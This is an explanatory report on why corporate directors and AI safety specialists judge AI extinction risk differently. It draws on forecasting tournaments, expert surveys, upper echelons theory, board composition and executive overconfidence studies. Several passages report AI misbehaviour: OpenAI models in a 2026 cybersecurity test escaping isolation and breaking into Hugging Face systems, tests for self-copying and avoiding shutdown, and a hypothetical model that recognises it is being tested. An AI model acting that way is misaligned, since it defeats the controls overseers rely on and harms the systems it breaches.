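The 2023 project shows why the specialists, who were less wrong about how fast AI would improve, are not necessarily less wrong about extinction. The chance of a catastrophe of this kind is roughly the chance that powerful AI arrives multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if it does.

The two sides hardly disagreed about the first factor, how capable AI would become. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median worried participant gave 88%. Dividing the catastrophe forecasts by these figures gives the second factor, the chance of catastrophe if AI becomes that capable, as about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the worried group. These results are rough, because medians don't divide exactly, but nearly the whole gap lies in the second factor. The sceptics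 thought that killing everyone would remain difficult even for a very capable AI, that fewer systems would develop goals that led to this, and that society would respond better than the worried group expected, none of which can be tested with benchmark scores.

The superforecasters' error about AI progress still gives them some reason to revise their estimates of the danger. After the 2022 tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labour, arrives by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the specialists raised theirs from 2% to 6%. By their own reasoning, superforecasters who had underestimated AI progress should have been several times more worried, though still much less worried than the specialists.

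Much of the remaining disagreement is about timing. With the same assumption but a deadline of 2200 instead of 2100, the medians were 3% and 7%. In the 2023 project, the sceptics gave a 30% chance of some very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. These outcomes included extinction and large falls in population or well-being. But a disagreement over timing is serious for a board deciding on next month's release, because a danger that is centuries away leaves time to learn from mistakes.

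The next few years may not bring the sides together either. One of the best tests they could find was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Both sides agreed the answer would be informative, but expected it to close only about 5% of the gap between them.

Events in 2026 also showed that people can disagree about what a demonstration means. In July, OpenAI models on a cybersecurity test bypassed the controls isolating them from the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, an AI company. Hall reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (2026) that some AI researchers saw this and similar incidents as early signs of catastrophe. Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, described them as generally security incidents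 and thought better security practice might be the more attainable place to start. Dinaburg declined to predict the longer-term future. A director who asks both security staff and AI safety staff about such an incident may therefore get different answers.

### Whether knowledge raises concern

If the people who know most about AI safety are the most worried, directors may be calm only because they know too little. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for this link between knowledge and worry among AI experts. "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe.

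Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and received 111 responses. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. Respondents rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and four from machine learning, and how far they agreed with nine statements about risk.

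Many respondents were unfamiliar with AI safety concepts. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name. This is the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. The figure was 58% for scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors. A third were unfamiliar with the alignment problem, the challenge of making AI reliably pursue human values and interests.

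People who knew AI safety concepts were more concerned. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it.

Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated only weakly (−0.23) with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers. The few safety researchers in the survey may also have produced much of this correlation. Their average scores are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered the questions about risk. On a scale where 5 means strong agreement, they averaged 1.57 on the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, while academics averaged 3.27 and industry staff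 3.57. Field's averages imply a correlation of around −0.4 between being a safety researcher and agreeing with that statement, which is stronger than the correlation with familiarity.

Fear of AI may also lead people to learn about AI safety, since someone who is already afraid has a reason to read about the subject and pick up its vocabulary. Similarly, people who can explain the twelve astrological houses probably believe in astrology more than most, but that isn't evidence for astrology. AI safety, unlike astrology, has experiments behind it, but a vocabulary test doesn't measure that support. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the Cambridge AI safety fellowship where Field did the study, and people apply for such a fellowship because they are already interested in the subject.

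In a small experiment, Field randomly assigned each participant to read one of four short texts. Three warned about technology, and the fourth, a magazine article that did not mention existential risk, served as a comparison. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. This is only weak evidence against the idea that knowledge raises concern, because each text took less than five minutes to read and only 87 people continued past this stage, about 22 per text.

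The sceptics in the 2023 project were experienced forecasters who heard much more of the worried side's arguments and barely changed their estimates. A director new to these arguments might respond differently, but a company should not expect a briefing on AI safety to persuade its board to accept the safety team's estimate.

### The case that specialists overrate the danger

There are good reasons to suspect that specialists overestimate the danger. People who think AI might kill everyone are more likely to take a job trying to prevent it, so a safety team would be full of worried people even if the danger were small. The tournament may have had the same problem. Readers commenting on the institute's 2023 announcement noted that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. That movement has long treated AI as a possible cause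 of extinction. The commenters also noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually committed to the subject.

But a view can be correct even if self-selection explains why a group holds it. Self-selection also affects company leaders. Someone convinced that frontier AI would end in disaster would be less likely to found a company to build it or join its board, so we should expect leaders to be more hopeful than average for the same reason that safety staff are more fearful.

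Specialists also have a narrow remit. A person whose job is to look for ways a model could cause harm will find many, and may lose sight of how often society manages such dangers. A similar focus may explain why heads of human resources gave talent shortages the highest score in the NC State and Protiviti survey. In the tournament, people who gave high risks for AI also tended to give high risks for pandemics and nuclear war, which suggests that a general outlook explains part of their worry about AI. It can't explain all of it, because the experts and superforecasters disagreed much less about nuclear war than about AI. A narrow focus also has advantages, since the AI specialists' forecasts of AI progress were closer to what happened.

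Fear of blame can also lead safety testers to object to a model's release. Suppose a tester thinks a model has a 1% chance of causing serious harm. If the tester approves it, there is a 1% chance of being the person who missed the danger. If the tester objects, there is a 99% chance that the objection was a false alarm, but few people will ever find out, because the model wasn't released and so nobody could see that it was harmless. If the blame for a miss is more than 99 times as heavy as the blame for a false alarm, objecting is the safer choice for the tester, regardless of what is best for the company or the public.

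Fear of blame might lead specialists to recommend too much caution, but a tester can object to a release and still honestly report a 1% chance of harm. Specialists also have a reason to avoid false alarms, because colleagues remember who delayed a launch. In the tournament, participants mostly knew each other by anonymous usernames and were not responsible for a release, yet the AI specialists' estimates were much higher, so fear of blame is unlikely to be the main reason for the gap there.

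Some critics reject the numbers. *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (Gold, 2026) argues that giving a probability implies expertise, although no established field has a record of predicting extinction by AI. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) objects that a percentage makes a claim with no data behind it seem authoritative. A question's wording can also change the answer. One reader of the institute's announcement noted that members of the public gave extinction risks about a million times lower when the question used odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages. An institute employee replied, in a personal capacity, that the effect was probably smaller for the tournament's participants.

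These are good reasons to distrust an estimate such as 10%, but they apply equally to 0.38% and to a director's unquantified claim that the danger is negligible. A board still has to decide whether to release the model, even if it refuses to estimate the chance of disaster.

### What company leaders and safety staff have said

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed publicly that AI could kill all humans and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Hubinger considered the risk from current models low. He worried about later systems that might improve themselves, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning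 AI far more capable than people.

Hubinger's estimate is high even for a specialist. The AI specialists in the 2022 tournament gave a median of 1.1% for extinction by 2050, so his figure is at least nine times theirs and covers a much shorter period. AI progressed rapidly in the four years between the two estimates, and the tournament's specialists might answer differently now.

Several company leaders have also given high figures. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at an Axios event in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Elon Musk, then head of the AI developer xAI, put the chance of AI ending humanity at about 10% or 20% in March 2024. But Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, put the chance below 1% in a 2023 post that Field cites.

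| Person and role at the time | Date | Event | Horizon | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, alignment science lead, Anthropic | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Above 10% |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive, Anthropic | September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | 25% |
| Elon Musk, head of xAI | March 2024 | AI ends humanity | None given | About 10–20% |
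| Yann LeCun, chief AI scientist, Meta | December 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI | None given | Below 1% |

Amodei's figure is higher than Hubinger's minimum, but the two men were estimating different things. Hubinger's estimate was for human extinction within ten years. Amodei's was for things going really badly, which could happen without killing everyone, and he gave no deadline. If he thought that two-fifths of those bad futures would involve extinction within ten years, his estimate for Hubinger's question would be 10%. The figures therefore don't show whether the two men agree or which of them is more worried.

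Other warnings did not include numbers. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who wrote an influential 2016 paper with Amodei and others, now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). Maxwell reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for "extreme caution". Amodei has warned against both complacency and fatalism. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), published in January, calls the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling. By September he was telling CBS News, "We need to slow down" (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026).

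It is therefore hard to argue that the people who run frontier developers all think the danger is small. At Anthropic, at least, there is no public evidence that the chief executive rates the long-run danger lower than the head of alignment science does. The line between leadership and safety staff is also unclear. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) calls Hubinger a "serving executive", which would make the best-known estimate from safety staff an estimate from leadership. Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage at which a company first builds a model's abilities, and was not a safety specialist.

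The public figures are a poor sample because leaders choose whether to give an estimate, and the figures come from chief executives and senior scientists. Outside directors rarely publish estimates, so these figures can't be used to test the claim about directors.

Public statements also may not match private beliefs. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) argues that executives' talk of apocalypse draws attention away from harms happening now, which would give them a reason to exaggerate. Coxon claims that many executives and senior researchers instead sound moderate in the press and express more fear in private, and both accounts could be true of different people.

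A leader who sincerely estimates a 25% chance of catastrophe won't necessarily be cautious. Stanciuc describes a trap in which everyone believes the risk is real but nobody stops, because stopping would leave the lead to a less careful rival. Suppose a chief executive thinks the chance of catastrophe is 25% if the company keeps building and 27% if it quits, while a safety researcher at the same company thinks it is 10% if the company keeps building and 9% if it quits. The chief executive wants to continue and the researcher wants to stop, even though the chief executive thinks the danger is much greater. They disagree about whether the company's participation raises or lowers the risk, which a single estimate of the chance of catastrophe doesn't show.

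A long-run estimate is also a poor guide to the risk from any particular release. Hubinger considers the risk over the coming decade frightening but the risk from today's models low. A chief executive could agree with him about the decade and still underestimate the risk from the model due out next month.

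## How career, rank and incentives shape the perception of risk

A director and a safety researcher can read the same test report and disagree about the danger because they have had different careers, hold different ranks, and stand to gain or lose different things from a release. Nearly all the research on these influences comes from ordinary companies and psychology laboratories.

### Upper echelons theory

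Upper echelons theory, which Hambrick and Mason set out in *Upper Echelons* (1984), is the best-known account of how careers affect leaders' judgement. They argued that the backgrounds of a company's top managers partly predict its strategy and results. Many theorists at the time thought managers made little difference, because habit and market pressure left companies with few choices.

Senior managers face far more information than anyone could take in. Hambrick and Mason argue that managers cope by relying on what they already know and value, which filters the information in three steps. Managers look at only some parts of the company and its surroundings (limited field of vision), notice only some of what they look at (selective perception), and make sense of what they notice by comparing it with things they have seen before (interpretation). Careful reasoning at the last step can't recover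 a fact the manager never saw, so two equally intelligent managers may reach opposite conclusions.

Knowledge and values are hard to measure, and few chief executives will take a psychological test. Hambrick and Mason therefore suggested that researchers use age, schooling, career history and financial position as rough signs of how a manager thinks. This made the theory easy to study, since these facts are in public records, but also led to the most serious objection to the theory.

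In a 2007 update, Hambrick argued that executives' backgrounds should matter most when they have wide discretion or a heavy workload. If laws, customs or owners dictate a decision, it makes little difference who takes it. Researchers have found that chief executives' characteristics affect company performance more in the United States than in Japan, where executives have less discretion, and that top teams' characteristics affect strategy more in computing than in natural gas. Workload matters because an overworked executive has less time to question a first impression. Hambrick also thought that the whole top team predicts a company's choices better than the chief executive alone, provided its members share information and decide together.

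By this reasoning, background should matter a great deal at a frontier AI developer, where leaders have few binding rules or settled practices to follow and are under pressure to release models quickly. The theory fits outside directors less well, because Hambrick and Mason wrote about the managers who run a company. A part-time director may have a light workload over the year but only an evening to read the papers for a release.

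### Two readers of one test report

To illustrate what the theory predicts, suppose a test report shows that a new model refused 99% of dangerous requests. Professional testers got around its safeguards in 3 of 200 attempts. In a few transcripts, the model wrote that it was probably being tested. Strengthening the safeguards would take six weeks and cost $40 million in lost sales.

A director who spent thirty years in corporate finance would probably see a summary and a sales forecast, but no transcripts. The $40 million would stand out, because the director is used to working with figures like that. Three successes in 200 attempts is 1.5%, and a lender would be content if only 1.5% of its loans went bad.

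A safety researcher who had read the transcripts would notice the model's remark about being in a test, since a model that recognises tests might behave worse in real use. The researcher would also read the 1.5% as the chance of success per attempt. If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. The director's habit of thought is sensible in banking, where a borrower defaults on a loan once, but it leads to the wrong answer here because an attacker can keep trying.

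Upper echelons theory predicts that people with different careers will notice different risks. It doesn't predict that finance directors will always rate danger lower, because how worried people are also depends on what their careers taught them. A banker who lived through the 2008 financial crisis may be quick to see that rare losses can happen all at once, and a researcher who has watched a dozen alarming results come to nothing may dismiss the next one.

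### Whether managers see their own department's problems

In the classic test, which predates the theory, Dearborn and Simon asked 23 executives on a training course, all from one large manufacturing company, to read a case of about 10,000 words on a steel company (*Selective Perception*, 1958). Each executive then wrote down the steel company's most important problem, the one a new president should deal with first.

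| Problem named | Executives from the department expected to name it | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 5 of 6 sales executives (83%) | 5 of 17 (29%) |
| Organisation of the company | 4 of 5 production executives (80%) | 4 of 18 (22%) |

These are large differences between very small groups. If an executive's department made no difference, there would be about a 3% chance that five or more of the ten people who named sales would come from the six-person sales group. The result for production executives is harder to interpret, because the organisation of a company isn't obviously a production manager's subject. Three of the four accounting executives also named sales. Dearborn and Simon pointed out that those three worked on the profitability of products, but this explanation came after the result, so it is weaker evidence than a prediction would have been.

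Thirty years later, Walsh (1988), in *Selectivity and Selective Perception*, ran a similar test using managers' full work histories and a measure of their beliefs about business. Walsh found that the managers' careers had little connection to their beliefs, and that their beliefs were only partly connected to the information they used. The managers, Walsh wrote, "did not emerge as simple-minded information processors". Walsh also doubted that Dearborn and Simon's data supported their conclusion.

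*Functional background as a determinant of executives' selective perception* (Waller, Huber and Glick, 1995), a field study of top executives, found that their job backgrounds had no effect on which changes they noticed outside the company. Background did partly determine which measures of the company's own performance they paid attention to.

Beyer, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (1997), in *The selective perception of managers revisited*, repeated both Dearborn and Simon's experiment and Walsh's, and concluded that the results differed because the procedures did. Dearborn and Simon had asked managers for the single most important problem, but managers named a wider range of problems when encouraged to look for more. Beyer and colleagues also found that the links between managers' areas of experience and the problems they noticed were mostly negative. Experience may therefore make people overlook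 some problems as well as notice others.

The findings may also conflict because Dearborn and Simon grouped executives by the department they worked in at the time, while Walsh looked at whole careers. A sales manager hears about sales every day and earns a bonus for them, so would naturally think of sales first, whatever jobs came before. This would also explain why heads of human resources worried so much about talent in the NC State and Protiviti survey. Together, the studies give stronger evidence for the influence of a person's present job than for that of a career that ended years ago. A retired finance chief on an AI developer's board may therefore be influenced more by what the board asks them to watch than by their old profession.

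If Beyer and colleagues are right, boards can also reduce the problem with little effort. The chair can ask each director to list every serious concern about a release, which should bring out more concerns than asking only for the main one, as Dearborn and Simon did in their study.

### Why a career is a poor guide to beliefs

Many researchers who study how managers think reject age, schooling and job history as proxies for what managers believe, and argue that one has to ask managers themselves. Two people can spend twenty years in the same kind of job and learn opposite lessons from it.

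*How Influential is Experience?* (Stimpert and Duhaime, 2008) surveyed top managers of large diversified companies, which own several different kinds of business, about how to run such a company. The answers fell into three broad sets of beliefs, but the study found no association between those beliefs and the managers' careers. A survey can miss a real but modest effect, but this result suggests that we can't infer an executive's beliefs from a CV.

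Their review of earlier work shows that the findings are unstable. Two research teams, using similar samples of large companies, tested whether chief executives from finance, accounting or law preferred to expand by buying other companies, while those from production or marketing preferred to build new businesses themselves. Only one team found this pattern.

Stimpert and Duhaime describe a 1980 argument by Hayes and Abernathy that American companies were becoming less competitive partly because more of their chief executives came from finance. Hayes and Abernathy thought these leaders knew too little about their companies' technology and customers, and favoured short-term profit over research. The same complaint could apply to a finance-trained director who supports a hasty AI release. But favouring short-term profit is different from thinking the danger is low, and a leader could do either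 without the other.

In the encyclopedia entry *Upper Echelons Theory* (Hambrick, 2016), Hambrick writes that dozens of studies have confirmed the theory's basic logic. But many of them compare leaders' backgrounds with their companies' decisions without examining whether those backgrounds change how leaders see the situation, as the theory claims. Lawrence, an organisation researcher, called this missing step a "black box".

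Skipping that step leaves open the possibility that companies choose leaders to suit a strategy they have already settled on. Suppose some AI developers decide to grow fast and sell shares to the public, and then recruit former finance chiefs to their boards. A researcher who later compares boards with strategies will find that developers with finance-trained directors grow faster, even if the new directors changed nothing. For the same reason, a finding that companies with more safety experts on their boards release models more cautiously wouldn't prove that adding an expert makes a board more cautious.

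In a survey of 263 directors in Latin America and the Caribbean, directors' use of AI did not vary meaningfully by age or gender. Cossi, who describes the survey for ECGI, a corporate governance institute, attributes more to curiosity and willingness to experiment. Directors with AI training were only modestly more confident about the subject. The survey covered the use and oversight of AI at ordinary organisations, and directors who enjoy using AI may still disagree about its dangers.

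### Power and optimism

Directors also outrank the specialists who advise them. *Power, Optimism, and Risk-Taking* (2006), by the psychologists Anderson and Galinsky, reports five studies on whether feeling powerful makes risks look smaller. In one, participants who were put in a powerful frame of mind judged various risks more optimistically. In another, people who felt more powerful during a negotiation revealed more about what they wanted, which is risky because the other side can exploit it.

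Anderson and Galinsky concluded that power led people to take risks by making them more optimistic about the risks, not by giving them more faith in their own abilities. Power would then lower a person's risk rating as well as raise their risk tolerance. If the effect extends to boardrooms, it could lead directors and specialists to disagree about risk even if they had the same careers and information.

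This research calls for caution because a prominent finding from the same field did not hold up. In *Power Posing*, Carney, Cuddy and Yap (2010) had 42 people hold either an expansive, powerful-looking posture or a cramped one, then offered them a small gamble. 86% of those in the expansive posture took it, compared with 60% of the others. When Ranehill and colleagues (2015) repeated the experiment with 200 people, the expansive posture made participants feel more powerful but not take more risks. This shows that a gap of 26 percentage points can disappear when researchers test more people, though it doesn't refute Anderson and Galinsky, who did not rely on posture.

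Even a reliable laboratory effect might not carry over to a board, because the participants felt powerful for only a few minutes and had little to lose. *Power, Risk, and the Status Quo* (Maner et al., 2007) found that people who strongly wanted power became more cautious when they had it and might lose it. A director may be in that position. Some OpenAI directors lost their seats after dismissing Sam Altman. For them, though, the risky act was confronting the chief executive, so a director who is cautious about losing a seat could approve a dangerous release.

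### What each side stands to gain or lose

Money is the most obvious incentive. Shareholders have reason to want the company to grow, but also to fear an accident that would ruin it. Stock options are more lopsided. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, so its value rises with the share price but can't fall below zero.

Suppose a share costs $100. A cautious plan would raise it to $105, and a reckless plan would send it to either $140 or $60, with equal chances. The reckless plan averages $100, so a shareholder who goes by averages prefers the cautious one. Someone with an option to buy at $100 gains $5 from the cautious plan and either $40 or nothing from the reckless one, an average of $20. The shareholder and the option holder agree about every probability, and neither counts harm to strangers, but the option holder should prefer the reckless plan.

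AI developers pay many of their employees, including safety staff, partly in shares, so shareholding cannot easily explain a gap between those staff and their leaders. Joshua Achiam, a long-time safety researcher at OpenAI who had become its chief futurist, testified in the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. The American Bazaar (2026) reports that he confirmed under cross-examination that his stake in OpenAI was worth more than $10 million. Altman, by contrast, told the US Senate in 2023 that he held no equity in OpenAI, though he had other business interests that could benefit from its success.

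A large stake doesn't show that Achiam's judgement is biased. He also testified about a staff meeting in February 2018, at which he called Musk's plan to rush toward artificial general intelligence unsafe and "reckless". Musk called him a jackass. Colleagues, including Dario Amodei, later gave Achiam a joke trophy urging him to keep being a jackass for safety. He had no such stake when he objected, because OpenAI did not set up its for-profit arm until 2019. Testing whether the money changed his views would require comparing what he said about similar risks before and after he received it, and any change might have other causes.

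The fraction of a person's wealth invested in the company may matter more than the amount. A wealthy outside director with 2% of their savings in an AI developer could recover from its collapse. For a researcher with 90% of their savings there, a collapse would be a personal disaster, and a long launch delay just before the company goes public might be one too. The researcher may therefore have more reason than the director both to fear an accident and to want the launch.

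The incentives described so far could affect what people choose without affecting how dangerous they think a release is. A bargaining experiment suggests that incentives can also change people's estimates. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of participants the same file on a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. One played the injured plaintiff and the other the defendant. Each privately predicted what a judge would award, and then the pair tried to settle.

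When participants knew their roles before reading the file, the plaintiffs' predictions were about $18,600 higher than the defendants'. When they learned their roles only after reading it, the gap was about $6,900. The share of pairs that failed to settle also fell, from 28% to 6%. Everyone had the same facts, so missing information can't explain the gap. Much of the bias seems to have developed during the reading, when participants who already knew their side could look for evidence that supported it.

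This resembles the filter in upper echelons theory, but it comes from a person's interests instead of their career. It could affect specialists too. A director who wants a launch may read a test report as a defendant would, and a researcher whose job is to find dangers may read it as a plaintiff would. The experiment also suggests having directors read the safety evidence and write down an estimate before they see the sales forecast. This would probably remove less of the bias than the experiment did, because they would still know they were directors of the company.

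Outside directors very rarely pay damages or settlements themselves, so personal liability may make them less cautious than one would expect. Black, Cheffins and Klausner (2006), in *Outside Director Liability*, found just 13 cases in about 25 years in which outside directors of American public companies had paid out of their own pockets in lawsuits over their board work. The company or its insurer usually pays. But insured directors still face the lawsuit and the publicity, and an AI catastrophe could produce claims far larger than any policy would cover.

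Chambers' *AI Governance Cyber Risk Board Imperatives* (2026), an article from a publisher of legal guides, argues that directors who can't demonstrate thoughtful oversight of AI increasingly face legal trouble, lower company valuations and lost deals. Such advice gives directors more reason to ask for reports and keep good minutes than to estimate the danger accurately, because a director can leave a careful record of a discussion and still get the probability wrong by a factor of ten.

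Directors and safety researchers build their reputations in different ways. Companies like to recruit experienced directors. According to *2026 Board Monitor US* (2026), a report by Heidrick & Struggles, which recruits executives and directors, people who had already served on a public company's board took 74% of the seats that Fortune 500 companies filled in 2025. A director who hopes for another seat has reason to avoid both a scandal and a name for being difficult. A scandal may never happen, but the other directors will notice an argument straight away. Safety researchers build their reputations partly among other safety researchers, who may admire someone who finds a danger that everyone else missed.

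Directors and specialists also face blame differently. A board decides as a group and can point to the experts it consulted, while a tester who approved a dangerous model may have signed the report alone. The tester therefore has more reason to put doubts in writing, after which the board can no longer say that nobody warned it. This should make directors more careful, but it could also lead them to prefer that staff raise some doubts only in conversation.

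### Who sits on the boards

If people's current work and knowledge affect what they notice, it matters how many directors know about AI. The Conference Board (2026), a business research organisation, examined what companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, disclosed about their directors. Between 2021 and 2025, disclosed expertise in AI rose from 1.5% to 2.7%, while disclosed expertise in technology of any kind rose from 20% to 51%. Over the last two of those years, the share of companies that disclosed AI as a risk rose from 12% to 83%.

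The Conference Board's announcement describes the 2.7% as a share "among S&P 500 directors" in one place but compares it with a share of companies in another. With around 11 directors on a typical board, 2.7% of directors would be about 150 people, while 2.7% of companies would be about 14 companies.

Other counts are much higher because they define expertise more loosely. Axios' *AI gaps in the boardroom are becoming a reputational risk* cites a report that found 13% of S&P 500 companies had at least one director with AI-related expertise. The accounting firm EY found that nearly half of Fortune 100 companies mentioned AI when describing their directors' qualifications in 2025. According to Corporate Compliance Insights (2025), the experience EY counted ranged from running a company with AI growth projects to completing a certificate in AI ethics. A director who led an AI growth project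 may know a lot about AI and also be more eager than most to use it.

The Conference Board also surveyed 130 executives, mostly at American public companies. Twenty-three per cent called their board highly fluent in AI, 51% moderately fluent, and 25% said it had little or no fluency. *AI Governance* (Morrison, 2026) describes the respondents as governance, sustainability and citizenship executives, so few are likely to be AI experts. Only 21% said their company planned to add directors with dedicated AI or technology expertise.

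New directors are more likely to come from finance. Spencer Stuart (2026), another recruitment firm, found that 34% of first-time public company directors joining S&P 500 boards were finance chiefs, bankers, investors or accounting executives. But first-time directors were only 24% of all new directors, so recruitment changes boards slowly.

These figures are for ordinary large companies, and the boards of frontier AI developers look quite different. At the end of 2025, the directors of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, included Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has studied how to break language models' safeguards. Bret Taylor and Adam D'Angelo, both former chief technology officers of Facebook, were also directors, as were an investor, a lawyer and a former head of the National Security Agency.

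Anthropic's board in February 2026 included Dario Amodei, who researched AI safety before co-founding the company, and Jay Kreps, a software engineer who co-founded the data company Confluent. It also included Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Yasmin Razavi, an investor; and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors.

Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, has more scientists on its board than most companies do. The directors elected in 2025 included the computer scientist John Hennessy, who chaired the board, the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Frances Arnold, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin. Two others had been finance chiefs, one at Goldman Sachs and one at the drug company Gilead. The board also oversees a search engine, an advertising business and a fleet of driverless cars, so its members can give AI safety only part of their time.

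Ignorance of technology therefore explains any gap at these three companies less well than it would at a typical large company. But few of these directors have much experience testing models for danger, which is a different skill from building software or running an AI business. Kolter and Amodei are exceptions, and they may have more in common with a safety researcher than with the former finance chiefs on these boards. A survey that reported only directors' average view would hide that difference.

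## Studies of executive overconfidence

Careers and incentives may lead a director and a specialist to rate the same danger differently, but they don't show which is wrong. Research on overconfident executives comes closer to showing this, because much of it compares executives' beliefs with what happened. But those beliefs were about money, and the executives worked at ordinary companies between 1980 and 2018.

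Overconfidence can mean holding estimates that are too favourable, or holding them with too much certainty. Suppose a finance chief expects a new factory to return 15% a year and is almost sure it will return between 13% and 17%. Suppose also that similar factories return 8% on average, which makes the estimate too favourable, and that their returns range from −10% to 26%, which makes it too certain. A person can make either mistake without the other. Both make a disaster look less likely than it is, but someone who is too certain also underestimates the chance of an unusually good result.

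### Options that executives keep too long

In *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*, Malmendier and Tate (2004) inferred chief executives' beliefs from how the executives handled their own stock options, because nobody can observe those beliefs directly.

A chief executive's stock options usually last ten years and give the right to buy shares at the price on the day of the grant. The executive can exercise them after about four years. An outside investor holding the same options would normally wait, because the share price may rise further and the investor's other holdings cushion a fall. A chief executive can't sell the options or bet against the company's shares to offset the risk, and may lose the job as well as the money if the company does badly. Once the share price has risen far enough, a cautious chief executive should therefore exercise the options, sell the shares and invest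 the money elsewhere.

Malmendier and Tate took their threshold from an existing model of when executives should exercise their options. For a moderately cautious executive with two-thirds of their wealth in the company, the threshold is a share price 67% above the option price by the fifth year. If the option price is $100 and the shares reach $167, the executive can collect $67 a share. They class executives as overconfident if they pass up such a gain at least twice. Their second measure, which later researchers have used widely, counts anyone who keeps an option until its last year. By then, the share price was typically about 250% above the option price, so these executives had passed up large and certain gains.

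The second measure classed 85 of 661 chief executives of large American companies, or 13%, as overconfident. It picks out an unusual minority and doesn't show that executives as a group are too optimistic. It would also be hard to use at AI developers, because it requires years of public records of executives' stock options.

Malmendier and Tate predicted that overconfident executives would invest too much when the company had cash and hold back when it didn't, because they would think the market was underpricing the new shares they would have to sell. With the 67% threshold, overconfident chief executives invested about 23 cents more than their peers out of each additional dollar of cash flow. With the second measure, the figure was 18 cents, which was no longer statistically significant once Malmendier and Tate allowed for repeated observations of the same company. The figure was about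 50 cents, and clearly significant, at the companies most short of their own funds.

Malmendier and Tate (2007), in *Who Makes Acquisitions?*, found that overconfident chief executives bought at least one company in 16% of the years studied, compared with 11% for other chief executives. They estimated that the odds of buying one were 65% higher for overconfident chief executives. Investors also reacted less favorably to their deals. Over the three days around an announcement, the buyer's shares fell by an average of 0.90% relative to the market when the chief executive was overconfident, and by 0.12% otherwise.

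### Other reasons to keep an option

If executives kept options because they had inside information that the shares would rise, waiting should have earned them more. Executives who kept options until the last year would on average have done slightly better by using them a year earlier and buying the S&P 500 index, though the difference could be due to chance. The 2004 study is less clear-cut. Among executives who waited past the 67% threshold, the average return was about four percentage points a year above the index's, but only about half of them beat it.

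Better evidence comes from the executives who lost money by waiting to use their options, since they are unlikely to have known something the market didn't. Malmendier and Tate found that these executives' investment depended on cash flow just as strongly as that of the overconfident group as a whole. In the takeover study, too, the executives who should have used their options earlier made significantly more acquisitions.

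Other explanations account for only part of the pattern. Executives may keep options to signal to investors that the company is doing well, but then investors should have welcomed their takeovers. Waiting to exercise them also postpones taxes, but that doesn't explain the takeovers. A taste for risk could explain both, but Malmendier and Tate found that these executives were especially inclined to buy companies in unrelated industries, an odd choice for someone seeking risk because it diversifies the company.

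Overconfidence fits these results best, but Malmendier and Tate reached that explanation by ruling out others. *What Is CEO Overconfidence?* (Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina, 2020) tested it against personality assessments from four-hour interviews that a consulting firm conducted, mostly before the candidates became chief executives. Those who later held their stock options until the last year before expiry had scored lower on analytical skill, listening and openness to criticism. One would expect this of overconfident people, and these weaknesses would be a problem in someone who has to hear a safety team's objections. But only nine of the 67 chief executives were in this group, and the interviewers did not rate overconfidence itself.

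### The finance chiefs' forecasts

How long executives hold their stock options does not show whether they are too certain. An executive who underestimated how much share prices swing would see less value in waiting and might exercise the options early. To measure certainty, researchers need to ask executives to forecast a range and then check how often the result falls inside it.

*Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) tested whether executives were well calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence matched the results. It used a survey that Duke University sent to senior finance executives, mostly finance chiefs, every quarter from June 2001 to March 2011. Each executive predicted the return on the S&P 500 over the next year. They also gave a low and a high figure, judging that the return had a 1-in-10 chance of falling below the first and a 1-in-10 chance of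 rising above the second. If the executives were well calibrated, 80% of returns would have landed between the two figures.

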